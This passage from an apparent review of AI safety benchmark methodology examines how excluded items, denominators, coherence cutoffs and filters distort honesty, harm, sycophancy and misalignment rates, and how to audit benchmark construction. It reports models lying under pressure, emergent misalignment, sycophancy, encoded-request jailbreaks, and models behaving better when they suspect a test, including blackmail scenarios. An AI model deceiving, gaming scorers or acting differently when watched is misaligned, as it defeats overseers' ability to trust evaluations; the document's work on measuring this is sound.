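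The exclusion identity relates the lie rate on the included prompts to the overall lie rate. Under MASK's definition, a model can't lie if it has no belief, so the lie rate on the excluded prompts is zero. Half of model A's prompts are excluded, so its overall rate is 0.5 × 20% = 10%. A tenth of model B's are excluded, so its overall rate is 0.9 × 16.7% = 15%. The break-even threshold for a filter doesn't apply here because it assumes that both models have the same excluded share.

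The second comparison also uses different prompts for each model. A's 20% comes from 500 prompts and B's 16.7% from 900. If B's extra prompts are about obscure facts, and B lies less about those, the gap could come from the prompts rather than the models. A fairer test would compare the models only on prompts where both have a belief. There must be at least 400 of these, since A lacks a belief on 500 prompts and B on 100.

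### How MASK counts lies

MASK itself uses all its examples as the denominator. Besides lies and honest answers, Ren and colleagues record two other outcomes:

- **Evasive.** The model avoids a clear statement under pressure. "Some people say" counts as evasive.
- **No belief.** The model doesn't know the answer, or its answers to the neutral question are inconsistent. For true-or-false claims, the test also asks two indirect questions and requires those answers to be consistent.

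Some prompts supply all the relevant facts, so they don't need separate questions about what the model believes. The honesty score is one minus the share of responses that are lies, so evasive answers and missing beliefs raise it as much as honest answers do. A model that replied to everything with random letters would get a perfect score.

This matters for one of the main findings, which is that models trained with more computing power tended to have lower honesty scores (a rank correlation of about −0.60 across 27 models). Larger models also hold consistent beliefs more often, which gives them more opportunities to lie. Ren and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the no-belief cases in Appendix D, and the negative correlation weakened. They also used a stricter metric, which runs each pressure prompt ten times and counts a lie if the model lies even once. The correlation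 on that metric was already weaker, and it disappeared when they removed the no-belief cases.

Ren and colleagues conclude from the remaining correlation that as models learn more, they lie about the extra knowledge more often than they refuse or answer honestly. The reanalysis also suggests that part of the original trend came from small models that had too few beliefs to contradict. It does not support the idea that larger models are more honest.

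The choice of denominator also reverses some comparisons between individual models. The last column below is calculated from their published rates:

| Model | Lies | Honest | Neither | Lies as a share of lies and honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% | 48.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 35.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% | 21.6% | 50.4% | 56.5% |
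| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.4% | 27.7% | 38.9% | 54.7% |
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 81.6% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, had the lowest lie rate of the models tested, about half that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But it was either honest or lying on only 27% of the examples, and it lied on almost half of those.

Unlike Appendix D, the last column also removes evasive answers, which the published rates don't separate from missing beliefs. Removing evasions is harder to justify, because a model that declines to write a false press statement may have behaved well. If it evades 90 of 100 such requests and lies on the other ten, a lying rate that excludes evasions would be 100%. A builder who wants to measure lying among cases with a clear belief should drop the missing beliefs and keep the evasions.

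### Ambiguous answers from small models

A model can also look safe in tests of harmful content because it lacks ability. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) tested 26 small open models, with 124 million to 4 billion parameters, on five benchmarks. On the four safety benchmarks, it scored each response as harmful (0), ambiguous (0.5) or safe (1).

Many of the responses were ambiguous. Prompts received more ambiguous labels when the models' replies were less fluent, less coherent and less related to the question. Models that had learned to follow instructions tended to have fewer ambiguous responses. This supports measuring incapacity separately from safety, although the evidence is correlational and nobody checked the ambiguous responses by hand.

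The usual half point can make a weak model look safer than a capable one. On AIR-Bench 2024, GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, gave 7% harmful, 69% ambiguous and 24% safe responses. The much newer Llama 3.2 3B gave 43%, 7% and 50%. Their scores depend on what happens to the ambiguous responses:

| Treatment of ambiguous responses | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Half a point each | 59% | 53% |
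| Count as safe | 93% | 57% |
| Drop | 77% | 54% |
| Count as harmful | 24% | 50% |

Dropping the ambiguous responses increases GPT-2 Small's lead. The score then compares only clear refusals with clear harm, but it no longer shows that the model produced either one on only 31% of the prompts. Counting ambiguous responses as harmful reverses the ranking, but it gives harmless gibberish the same score as instructions for a crime.

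Shaik and colleagues suggest multiplying the average score by the share of responses that are not ambiguous, which gives 0.18 for GPT-2 Small and 0.49 for Llama 3.2 3B. They present the result as a diagnostic, not a calibrated measure of safety. This is sensible because it still combines ability and safety in one number. The three separate percentages are more informative and take up little more space.

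Which responses are ambiguous also depends on the judge. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B gave 75% of the responses the same label. In 21% of cases, one judge called a response ambiguous and the other called it safe or harmful. In only 4% did one call it safe and the other harmful. Ambiguity mattered much less on Simple Safety Tests, a set of 100 short and plainly unsafe prompts. GPT-4o called only 6% of those responses ambiguous, and the rankings barely changed with how ambiguous responses were scored.

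### Coherence cutoffs

A capable model can also become incoherent if further training damages it. This complicates research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues, who discovered the effect in 2025, had a judge model rate each answer's alignment and coherence separately, from 0 to 100.

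Later researchers have mostly kept this method. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, follow Betley and colleagues in counting an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains that the coherence cutoff avoids counting gibberish or refusals that happen to get a low alignment rating. But the cutoff also excludes confused answers that are harmful, such as a rambling reply that includes a dangerous dose of a drug.

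Researchers also differ in how they treat incoherent answers. Domingues and colleagues remove them from the denominator, while *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports misaligned answers as a share of all answers judged. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are coherent, and 300 of those are misaligned. After more harmful training, only 100 are coherent, and all of them are misaligned. Coherent, misaligned answers fall from 30% to 10% of all answers but rise from 33% to 100% of coherent answers. Nadaf saw a similar pattern when strengthening an internal signal that made a model misbehave. At the highest strength, the overall rate fell only because fewer answers were coherent, and all the coherent ones were misaligned.

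Neither rate is enough without the share of answers that were coherent. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on 13 datasets and found that this share fell, on average, for every model, with the largest drop (26.5 percentage points) for Qwen3-8B. They warn that the remaining answers may be a skewed sample. In an experiment reported in *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), the model generated 1,200 answers, of which 918 were coherent, and 54 of those (5.9%) were misaligned. The rate over all 1,200 could be anywhere from 4.5% to 28%, depending on how many of the other 282 were judged misaligned.

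Results can also depend on whether a score exactly at the cutoff counts. Nadaf accepts a coherence score of exactly 50, while Domingues and colleagues require more than 50. Judge models tend to give certain scores more often than others. Nadaf's judge used only about ten different alignment scores, so many answers can fall exactly on a threshold. When Gupta and colleagues re-scored identical answers, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether scores at the threshold counted.

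In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) use a cutoff of 99 in one version of their test. In some experiments, they drop answers that are mostly Python code, because those experiments train models on insecure code. This isolates misbehaviour that has spread to ordinary conversation, but hides how often the model gives people code they didn't ask for. They also drop answers that the judge marks as refusals.

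Domingues and colleagues treat refusals differently depending on the behaviour they are measuring. For dangerous content and three other harms, a refusal is a good response, so they keep it in the denominator. For hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination, a refusal leaves nothing to compare with the reference answer, so they drop it. Suppose a model makes something up in 100 of 1,000 answers and then starts refusing 500 questions that it used to answer correctly. Its hallucination rate rises from 10% to 20%, although it makes up no more answers than before. Domingues and colleagues report refusal rates separately, so readers can notice such a change.

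### Requests that never reach the model

Many AI companies run filters that check requests before passing them to the model. A benchmark that uses a company's ordinary interface therefore tests the filters and the model together, and some responses may provide no evidence about the model.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade and colleagues, 2026), an updated version of AIR-Bench 2024, tested 14 models on 2,680 prompts in four languages. A score of 1 means that a model refused everything. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1, but only because the companies' filters blocked every prompt. The other 12 models scored between 0.17 and 0.89.

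Counting a blocked request as safe is reasonable if the benchmark is meant to measure the service that customers use. But it hides how the model would behave if someone got past the filter or used the model without one. Dropping the blocked requests would leave no results for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. Their unsafe rates on these prompts without the filter could be anything from 0% to 100%, by the exclusion identity.

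A score that leaves out the requests a filter blocked is easy to misread. Suppose the filter blocks 600 of 1,000 harmful requests and the model complies with 80 of the 400 that get through. The unsafe rate is 8% for the service and 20% for the model on the requests it received. But the requests that the filter missed may be subtler than the ones it blocked. Without the filter, the model's rate on all 1,000 could be anywhere from 8% to 68%, depending on how it responds to the other 600. To measure that rate, testers need access to the model with the filter switched off.

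A filter that blocks every harmful prompt may also block many harmless ones. *AIR-BENCH Live* did not measure this, so its perfect scores don't show whether the two services were well protected or just overcautious. Evaluators should therefore also test harmless prompts with the same filters on, and count each one that is blocked as a failure.

### Disputed labels in C-SafeQA

C-SafeQA, a Chinese safety benchmark, excludes responses from its unsafe rate if its builders could not settle whether they were safe or unsafe. These responses get a third label, and the rate is the number of unsafe responses divided by the number of safe and unsafe ones. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 37,660 responses from four models to prompts that were either direct or used one of 21 techniques to disguise a harmful request. AI judges supplied most of the labels, and experts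 checked a sample.

Only 465 responses, or 1.2%, were disputed, so the rule hardly affects the overall result. But 365 of the disputed responses came from two techniques. In one, the user asks for an encoded answer. In the other, the user encodes the request, and the model has to decode it first.

| Prompts | Safe | Unsafe | Disputed | Unsafe rate without disputed responses | Possible rate with them |
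|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30,116 | 7,079 | 465 | 19.0% | 18.8% to 20.0% |
| Encoded answer | 1,750 | 187 | 215 | 9.7% | 8.7% to 18.7% |
| Encoded request | 607 | 319 | 150 | 34.4% | 29.6% to 43.6% |

Among encoded answers, more were disputed than unsafe, so the true unsafe rate could be almost twice the reported figure. Excluding disputed responses isolates clear violations but may hide harmful material that a user could easily decode. So a benchmark that excludes few responses overall may still be unreliable in some parts.

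Yang and colleagues also count three empty responses as safe refusals. These three can't affect the result here, but the same rule would overstate the safety of a model that often returned nothing because of a technical fault.

C-SafeQA also tests automated safety judges. The dataset's documentation, SparkShieldLab's *C-SafeQA*, tells users to exclude disputed reference labels and any judge output that software can't convert into a label. One judge, NeMoGuard, produced 627 of these unusable outputs, while four others produced none. If a judge tends to produce unusable outputs on difficult responses, excluding those outputs makes it look more accurate than it would be in practice.

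The rule for a judge that itself answers "disputed" is better, because users calculate the results twice, once counting those answers as safe and once as unsafe. On the disguised prompts, counting them as unsafe raised the share of unsafe responses that the judge Qwen3Guard caught from 45% to 60%, but also raised its false alarm rate from 7% to 15%. Builders could report models' unsafe rates both ways too.

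### Sycophancy tests that start from a correct answer

Researchers testing for sycophancy often ask a model a factual question, challenge its answer and record whether the answer changes. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) points out that a single rate of changed answers can combine cases where the model gives in to a false claim with cases where it corrects a mistake.

A common solution is to count only questions that the model first answers correctly. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) uses 1,000 questions that all its models initially get right, and counts only changes from correct to incorrect. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) also requires a model to stay correct when the answer options swap places, which removes some lucky guesses. These rules isolate a model's tendency to abandon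 answers it appears to know, but they don't measure how it responds when the user is right.

Measuring sycophancy only on questions a model first answers correctly can reward it for rejecting valid corrections. Suppose a model first answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. When a user challenges its answers, it gives up 60 of the correct ones and accepts valid corrections to 300 of the 400 wrong ones. After training to reduce sycophancy, it gives up only 12 correct answers but accepts only 80 corrections. The conditional sycophancy rate, the share of initially correct answers it gives up, improves from 10% to 2%, while the number of correct final answers falls from 840 to 668.

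*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) measures two rates. The first is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects without giving any new information, which counts as a failure. The second is how often the model corrects a wrong answer when the user supplies relevant evidence, which counts as a success. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) similarly separates agreement with a user's false claim from agreement with a true one.

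Using only questions that every model gets right makes the comparison fairer, because all the models are scored on the same questions. But it also favours easy questions, because the models' own answers determine which ones are included. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* found that pressure had several times as much effect on questions where a model was already close to changing its answer. Questions that every model gets right probably include fewer of these, so the score may underestimate how often users could persuade a model to abandon a correct answer.

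A model can also give in partway by becoming uncertain. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) lets models answer "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain" and records changes between all three. A test that counts only changes from correct to incorrect misses a model that moves from "Uncertain" to the user's false belief. It also misses one that switches from a correct answer to "Uncertain", so training could lower the sycophancy rate by making the model hedge more.

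### Runs in which a model suspects a test

A model may behave better when it believes it is being tested. Testers can look for signs of this belief in its written reasoning and then drop the affected runs or give them less weight.

Anthropic's recent system cards give examples of the second approach. Anthropic withheld the full results of tests in which Claude Haiku 4.5 could commit blackmail or attempt murder, according to the system card quoted by Willison (2025). The model often said it was being tested, and Anthropic expected that it also suspected this in other runs without saying so. In 2026, Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to the system card, as quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo found no extreme misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo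 didn't regard the results as strong evidence. In both cases, the testers discounted a whole set of results instead of calculating a new rate from the remaining runs.

Excluding runs in which a model voices suspicion that it is being tested can change its measured rate of misbehaviour. Suppose a model voices suspicion in 400 of 1,000 runs and misbehaves in 4 of them, while it misbehaves in 30 of the other 600. The rate is 3.4% over all runs and 5% over the runs without voiced suspicion. The second figure is meant to isolate behaviour when the model thinks its actions are real, but this interpretation has three problems.

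A model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic examined the model's internal activity. The results suggested that in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, the model privately considered the possibility that it was being tested. A rule that excludes runs based on what the model writes would keep any of these in which it didn't mention that possibility.

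Dropping runs can also change the mix of scenarios. Clear cases of voiced suspicion in Mythos Preview came mainly from the most extreme scenarios and from those designed to suggest a test. Removing those runs would leave milder scenarios, so the 5% in the example might be a poor guide to how the model behaves when the stakes are high. Mythos Preview also mentioned tests about 30% more often than Opus 4.6, which Anthropic attributed mostly to more refusals and a change in how the model worded them. If a model tends to mention tests when it refuses, dropping those runs removes safe responses and makes the model look worse.

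Deciding which runs to drop can be hard. OpenAI describes a model that reasoned in detail about how software would score its answer, but referred to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment". A reviewer could reasonably classify this either as suspicion of a test or as an attempt to get a high score in training.

Experiments that edit a model's reasoning measure the effect of suspicion more directly, because they compare the same scenario with and without remarks about being tested. In one experiment, described in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, removing these remarks made covert misbehaviour more common and inserting them made it less common. But Jonnalagadda (2026) cites a study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which similar edits had little effect on open-weight models, so the effect may differ between models. Even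 a successful edit changes only the written reasoning, and the model may still suspect a test after the remark is gone.

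## Auditing a construction pipeline

Anyone with a benchmark's candidate pool and construction rules can measure how much the rules changed its scores. An auditor rebuilds the set of kept items, calculates the excluded share for each rule and risk category, scores a sample of the rejected items, recalculates the results without each rule, and publishes the record. Most published audits check only the items a benchmark kept, so they can find wrong labels but not missing cases.

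### Rebuilding the kept set

The auditor needs the pool, the rules and the order in which the builders applied them. Running the rules on the pool should reproduce the published items. Jaccard similarity between the two sets of items measures how closely they match. In the example of 10,000 fraud prompts, the builders kept 7,000. If the stated rule also selects 7,000, but only 6,500 of them match the published ones, the similarity is 6,500 shared prompts divided by the 7,500 in either set, or 0.87. The documentation then doesn't account for the other 1,000 prompts.

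To check a rule such as reviewer agreement, the auditor also needs each reviewer's vote.

The excluded share, W, is more useful by category than overall. Suppose the pool contains 4,000 prompts about phishing, 3,000 about forged documents and 3,000 about misleading sales claims. The reviewers disagree on 400, 600 and 2,000, respectively. They disagree most about sales claims because people find it hard to say where sales talk becomes fraud. W is 0.3 overall, but 0.1 for phishing, 0.2 for forged documents and 0.67 for sales claims.

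Justin Li proves that when a rule removes more than half of the cases, the kept cases alone can't establish which of two models has the higher overall AUC, a ranking metric, however large the lead. The same arithmetic applies to unsafe rates. If model A responded safely to all 1,000 kept sales prompts but to none of the 2,000 excluded ones, and model B did the opposite, A's overall unsafe rate would be 67% and B's would be 33%.

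### Scoring a sample of the rejects

The next step is to draw rejected items at random, run the model on them and apply the benchmark's usual scorer. In the fraud example, the model responded unsafely to 1% of the kept prompts, so its rate over the full pool could be anywhere from 0.7% to 30.7%. Suppose the auditor scores 50 of the 3,000 rejected prompts and finds 5 unsafe responses. The estimated rate on the rejects is 10%, and the estimated overall rate is:

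0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.7%

Fifty is a small sample. For 5 out of 50, the Wilson interval, a standard way to express uncertainty in a proportion, is about 4.3% to 21.4%. Putting both limits into the same formula gives an overall range of 2.0% to 7.1%.

| Rejected prompts scored | Unsafe responses | Estimated overall rate | Range for the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.7% to 30.7% |
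| 50 | 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% to 2.8% |
| 50 | 5 | 3.7% | 2.0% to 7.1% |
| 200 | 20 | 3.7% | 2.7% to 5.2% |
| 500 | 50 | 3.7% | 3.0% to 4.6% |

The first 50 prompts narrow the range from 30 points to about 5, and the next 450 narrow it by only another 3.5. The first row's range covers every possible result, and the other rows give 95% ranges that treat the rate on the kept prompts as exact. Accounting for the uncertainty in that rate would widen these ranges by less than 0.2 points at either end.

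When the rejects are contested items, the auditor can score the sample under each reasonable reading of the policy. If a stricter reading counted 12 of the 50 responses as unsafe, the overall estimate would rise from 3.7% to 7.9%. Mixing the rejects with kept items before judging also helps, because the judges then don't know which are which.

Comparing two models takes a much larger sample. In the earlier example, model A led model B by 2 points on the kept set, so B needed a lead of 4.67 points on the excluded set to cancel that. Suppose A responds unsafely to 10% of the sampled excluded prompts and B to 4%. B's 6-point lead would reverse the ranking, but with 50 prompts the margin of error is about 10 points either way. Reducing it to 2 points would take a sample of roughly 900 of the 3,000 excluded prompts, if the two models fail independently. Li points to existing methods that settle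 a comparison with fewer labels by choosing which items to label next. An auditor who uses one needs to record each item's chance of selection for the sample to also give an unbiased overall rate.

### Recalculating the results without each rule

Most pipelines have several rules, and their effects overlap. Suppose the fraud benchmark also had a length limit, and 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts exceed it. Reviewers also disagreed on 600 of those, so the two rules together remove 3,400 prompts. Switching off only the length limit brings back 400 prompts, and switching off only the agreement rule brings back 2,400. The other 600 return only if both are off. An auditor who tests one rule at a time would never see how the model handles long prompts that reviewers disagreed on. The auditor should therefore also run the full pool or a sample of it.

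Haas and colleagues published scores after each stage of constructing SimpleQA Verified. These scores show each rule's effect only on the questions left by earlier rules, so a different order could have given different effects.

None of the audits described below scored the rejected items of a safety benchmark. The WMDP team came closest with a test on its 122 withheld biology questions, but that test covered only one of the team's rules. O'Brien and colleagues removed and scored WMDP questions, but those came from the published set, not the original rejects.

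### Ten benchmarks and their undocumented restrictions

The most thorough audit of excluded shares is Li's study of ten widely reused benchmarks, none of which is a safety benchmark. The ten benchmarks test link prediction (filling in missing facts in a database), product or place recommendation, and document search. Before inspecting any benchmarks, Li chose those used in one influential study or suite in each area, so they are not a random sample.

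Li could obtain the population the builders had selected from for seven of the ten benchmarks. Counted in the units each benchmark evaluates, these seven excluded between 20% and 99.97% of that population, and six excluded more than half. The 99.97% figure is for Amazon-Book, a recommendation benchmark, and counts pairs of a user and an item. The share of pairs kept is the share of users kept multiplied by the share of items kept, so a dataset that kept 1% of users and 3% of items would contain only 0.03% of the possible pairs. The percentages can't rank the benchmarks by quality because the unit differs between them.

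The other three could not be audited this way. The database behind FB15k-237 is a 2013 snapshot that nobody distributes any more, ogbl-collab requires an outside dataset of authors, and the raw data for Yelp2018 are subject to Yelp's terms of use. Safety benchmarks built from private chat logs would have the same problem.

Five of the ten had restrictions that their documentation did not fully describe:

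| Benchmark | What Li found in the files |
|---|---|
| WN18RR | The stated rule for its parent dataset produces a very different set of words (similarity 0.149), and the best simple rule reaches only 0.595 |
| FB15k-237 | The builders removed 71 entities that still had relevant facts, along with 4,555 training facts |
| YAGO3-10 | Both ends of a fact need at least ten facts, while descriptions mention only entities with at least ten relations |
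| ogbl-citation2 | A 2019 paper counts only if it has at least six references inside the dataset |
| Amazon-Book | The release contains only some of the users who meet the stated minimum of ten interactions |

A reader of the documentation would get the target population wrong, even though some of these differences look minor. For example, someone using ogbl-citation2 to choose a tool for recommending references might not realise that the benchmark leaves out papers with few references in the dataset. Li could determine the construction rule from published sources for only three of the ten.

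### ScopeCard

Li turned the method into a free tool called ScopeCard. The user supplies the released files, the population the benchmark is supposed to represent, and the evaluation protocol. ScopeCard then determines whether the files can support any conclusion about excluded cases. If they can, it calculates W and the break-even threshold for a comparison. It also tests whether a stated rule reproduces the release.

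Before calculating anything, the tool checks how many of the released items match the declared population. It stops if fewer than half do and warns if fewer than 95% do. It then searches four families of minimum-count rules, such as keeping every user with at least T interactions, for values of T from 1 to 40, and reports the best match in each family. A similarity of 1 counts as reproduced and 0.95 or more as approximately reproduced.

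A match does not prove that the builders used that rule. Li tested the tool on artificial releases with known rules, and in about a fifth of the runs without random errors, it returned a different rule that selected the same items. This does not affect predictions of which items are missing, but the two rules may select different items if the builders later apply their real rule to new data.

ScopeCard also distinguishes exclusion from sampling. If a team had drawn 7,000 of the 10,000 fraud prompts at random, the other 3,000 would still be missing from the release, but every prompt would have had the same chance of selection. The released files look the same whether the prompts were selected by a rule or at random. When the files don't show which method was used, ScopeCard reports only the share of the population they cover.

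Safety researchers could adopt ScopeCard's procedure more easily than its software, which they can't run on their own benchmarks as is. The software reads the file formats of link prediction, recommendation, search and pair classification, and it looks for rules based on counts. It can't reproduce a toxicity cut-off, a vote among reviewers or a panel of models, and its user tests so far have been internal.

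### Faults in the items that remain

Audits of item quality are much more common, and with automation they take little effort. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used AI agents to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. One agent collected the instructions, tests and reference answers for each task. Another, running on Claude Opus 4.7, looked for faults in the instructions, the test environment or the scoring. It had to imagine giving the instructions to five experienced people and judge whether most of them could produce a solution that the tests would accept. A fault was major if even expert knowledge could not make up for what was missing.

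The agent found major faults in 25.7% of all tasks. The rate was lowest in mathematics, at 13.2%, and highest in the safety and alignment group, at 42.2%. That group contained 3,900 tasks from 22 benchmarks. About half of its problems concerned scoring, which often depends on another language model or a detailed marking scheme.

The 42.2% needs some caution because the group includes BenchmarkCards, which documents other benchmarks, and PrefCleanBench, which is about cleaning preference data. The agent flagged 312 of the 316 tasks in these two. Without them, the share would still be about 37%. Rates also varied widely, from 6 of 200 tasks in SAGE-Eval to 176 of 200 in SeCodePLT. The researchers had excluded benchmarks with inherently subjective scoring, so the audit covers many fewer of the contested judgements that make safety hard to measure.

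People checked 56 of the auditing agent's major findings and fully agreed with 73%, or 91% counting partial agreement. If the 73% also held for safety tasks, nearly a third of those tasks would have a major fault. But the 56 findings came from 12 prominent benchmarks used mainly for claims about capability, so the agent may be more or less accurate on safety. The auditing agent also misses faults. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, independently repaired their benchmark, and Wang and colleagues counted 21 separate problems that the repairs addressed. A version of the auditing agent that could also read records of agents attempting the tasks had clearly found 14 of them.

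A different approach looks only at which models gave which answers. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected responses from 114 models to 20,986 items. The items came from four benchmarks that test judges of other models' responses, including some safety judgements, and three that test factual knowledge or mathematics. Their formula adds two terms to the one used to shorten safety tests:

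P(match with the answer key) = c + (d − c) ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

As before, θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. The new terms are c, a floor that accounts for lucky guesses, and d, a ceiling. When d is 1, a strong enough model will almost always match the key, but when d is 0, stronger models match it less often than weaker ones, which suggests that the key is wrong. Land and Bikel fitted each item with both values of d and flagged it when 0 explained the responses better.

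The audit flagged 874 items. GPT-5.4 weighed arguments from several strong models and judged that 81% of these items had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Among the 200 most strongly flagged items, 95% of those not judged subjective had a wrong key. According to one key, women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings. These verdicts are not an independent check, because the flags themselves came from disagreement involving strong models.

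Many errors came from construction rules. One part of RewardBench 2 kept an item only if two AI judges agreed on whether a response was accurate, yet the method still flagged 37 of the 380 items there. Requiring agreement does little to catch mistakes that both judges make.

The method has a serious weakness for safety because it assumes that more capable models are more likely to be right. If strong models shared an unsafe habit, such as explaining a dangerous procedure whenever the user claims to be a nurse, the method would flag the correct label as a mistake. Land and Bikel therefore treat a flag as a reason to review an item rather than to change its label. They also had to drop items on which all the generative models gave the same answer, so the method can't detect a wrong label if every model agrees with it. Many of the dropped items concerned safety. The initial filters removed 359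 of the 1,050 items in the easiest safety section of RM-Bench.

### Human review of every item

Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) checked every item in *ATBench* by hand. The benchmark has 1,000 records of AI agents using software tools, and tests whether other models can tell which records contain unsafe behaviour. Language models wrote the records. Software then removed those with impossible tool calls, and another model removed those that seemed implausible or whose labels did not match the behaviour.

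Five team members then reviewed the whole set, with two examining each record and a third settling any disagreement. They changed only 5 of the 1,000 safe-or-unsafe verdicts, four from unsafe to safe and one the other way. Among the unsafe records, they corrected 165 labels describing where the risk came from, how the agent failed or what harm resulted.

Five changes in 1,000 is a very good result, but the review's design made few changes likely. The model-based filter had already removed records with doubtful labels, and the reviewers were correcting existing labels instead of assigning their own. In a separate study, three people labelled 50 of the unsafe records independently. In 33% of cases, they disagreed with the final label for how the agent failed, while the full review had changed that label in only about 13%. Reviewers may tend to accept a label they have already seen, or many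 records may have more than one defensible label.

The review also covers only records that passed the filters. Li and colleagues describe the filters in detail but do not report how many candidates the filters removed, so the excluded share is unknown. The filtering model may have rejected some records as implausible because they contained strange failures.

In *BioEVAL*, Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) used a less labor-intensive design for a capability benchmark on bioengineering. They ran 21 models on 380 multiple-choice questions, then selected the 20 questions that the fewest models had answered correctly and 20 that every model had answered correctly. They shuffled these 40 together so that the expert reviewers would not know which were which. The experts wanted to revise or remove 16 of the 20 hardest questions and 5 of the 20 easiest. The team withheld all 21 and recalculated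 the scores on the other 359.

The easy questions were a useful comparison group because they showed that a quarter of the questions with perfect scores also needed changes. If the 340 unreviewed questions are no worse than the easiest ones, about 85 of them have similar problems.

### Removing flagged items is a new exclusion rule

A team that finds faulty items after release usually removes them, and scores then tend to rise. Wang and colleagues report that removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed the order of some models. Scores may have risen because the tests had been rejecting correct solutions, but an auditor can also mistake a difficult task for a faulty one, and removing difficult tasks raises scores too.

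An auditor can't tell from scores alone whether the removed tasks were impossible or just very hard. Suppose a model solves 60% of a benchmark's tasks, and removing 15% of them raises its score to 70%. By the exclusion identity, the model had solved only about 3% of the removed tasks, which is consistent with either explanation. The question matters most when the auditor has seen which attempts failed, because the removal then comes close to a model-based rule. Wang and colleagues tested whether the extra faults they found using records of agents' attempts merely reflected the agents' failures, and concluded that they did not.

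The number of tasks left in SWE-bench Pro, another set of programming tasks, depends on whose list of faults a team uses. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) needed a reliable subset for *One to More, More to One*, their study of how software agents are trained. They excluded 113 of the 731 tasks because of public reports of faulty environments and unreliable scoring, which left 618. The automated audit found major faults in 85 tasks and minor ones in another 142. Removing the tasks with major faults would leave 646, and removing both groups would leave 504.

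With 618 tasks, W is 15.5%. A model that solves 80% of them could have solved between 67.6% and 83.1% of the original 731. Zhao and colleagues handled this well by stating the filter and the reason for it, keeping the subset fixed, and also reporting results on the original set. Still, public fault reports are a biased way to select tasks, because a programmer whose correct solution fails a test has a strong reason to complain, while one whose broken solution passes may never notice.

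The same bias would make models look safer on a safety benchmark. In the fraud example, the model gave 70 unsafe responses to 7,000 prompts. Suppose its developer disputes 30 of the 70 prompts that drew unsafe responses, and the builders agree that they are ambiguous and remove them. The unsafe rate falls from 1% to 0.57%. Nobody has checked the 6,930 responses that the scorer called safe. If 1% of those are unsafe, a complete audit would find 69 more failures and raise the rate to about 1.6%.

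BioEVAL's comparison group of easy questions is a good way to limit this bias. For each disputed failure, builders can have the same reviewers examine a randomly chosen pass without telling them the result. Builders can also repair items instead of deleting them. Ye and colleagues intend to restore 19 of their 21 withheld questions once experts have revised them. Repairs should aim to keep what the item tested, as BBQ did when it rewrote faulty stories about stereotypes.

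Items with known errors are worth keeping in a separate file because they can help expose problems with the models being tested. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2, a model trained to judge responses, agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on benchmarks for such models, while similar models agreed with 38%. Agreeing with so many wrong labels suggests that the model had seen the benchmark or that its developers had tuned it too closely to similar data, though there could be another explanation.

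### Stale repositories and names that hide the method

An audit depends on someone maintaining the files and answering questions about them. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026. Of these, 137 had stale GitHub repositories and 96 had stale Hugging Face datasets. Stale files may still be complete, but the people who know why an item was removed have probably moved on. The catalogue also lists 165 benchmarks as English-only, which fits the strong bias towards English that Röttger and colleagues found in their review of open safety datasets.

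The catalogue records how each benchmark calculates its metrics, and the same name often covers different calculations. In one benchmark, a "safety score" measures whether a model withholds forbidden information. In another it averages several aspects of personalised safety, and in a third it gives different weights to different medical harms. An "attack success rate" may count every successful jailbreak, count similar ones only once, or grade them by severity. Solanke gives examples of such conflicts but has not counted how often they occur across the catalogue.

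These differences can change what an audit finds. Suppose an auditor scores 50 rejected prompts by counting every unsafe response, but the published rate counted only severe ones. Combining the two would overstate the overall rate even if the sample were perfectly representative. Solanke recommends that every release include a register of its metrics, listing the judge, the method of combining results and any departure from the usual definition.

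### What a release should document

Li recommends that builders declare the population and the unit they evaluate, state a rule that reproduces the release, and keep the decision made about each item. Combined with Solanke's register and a sample of the rejects, this fits on one page. For the fraud benchmark, the page might look like this:

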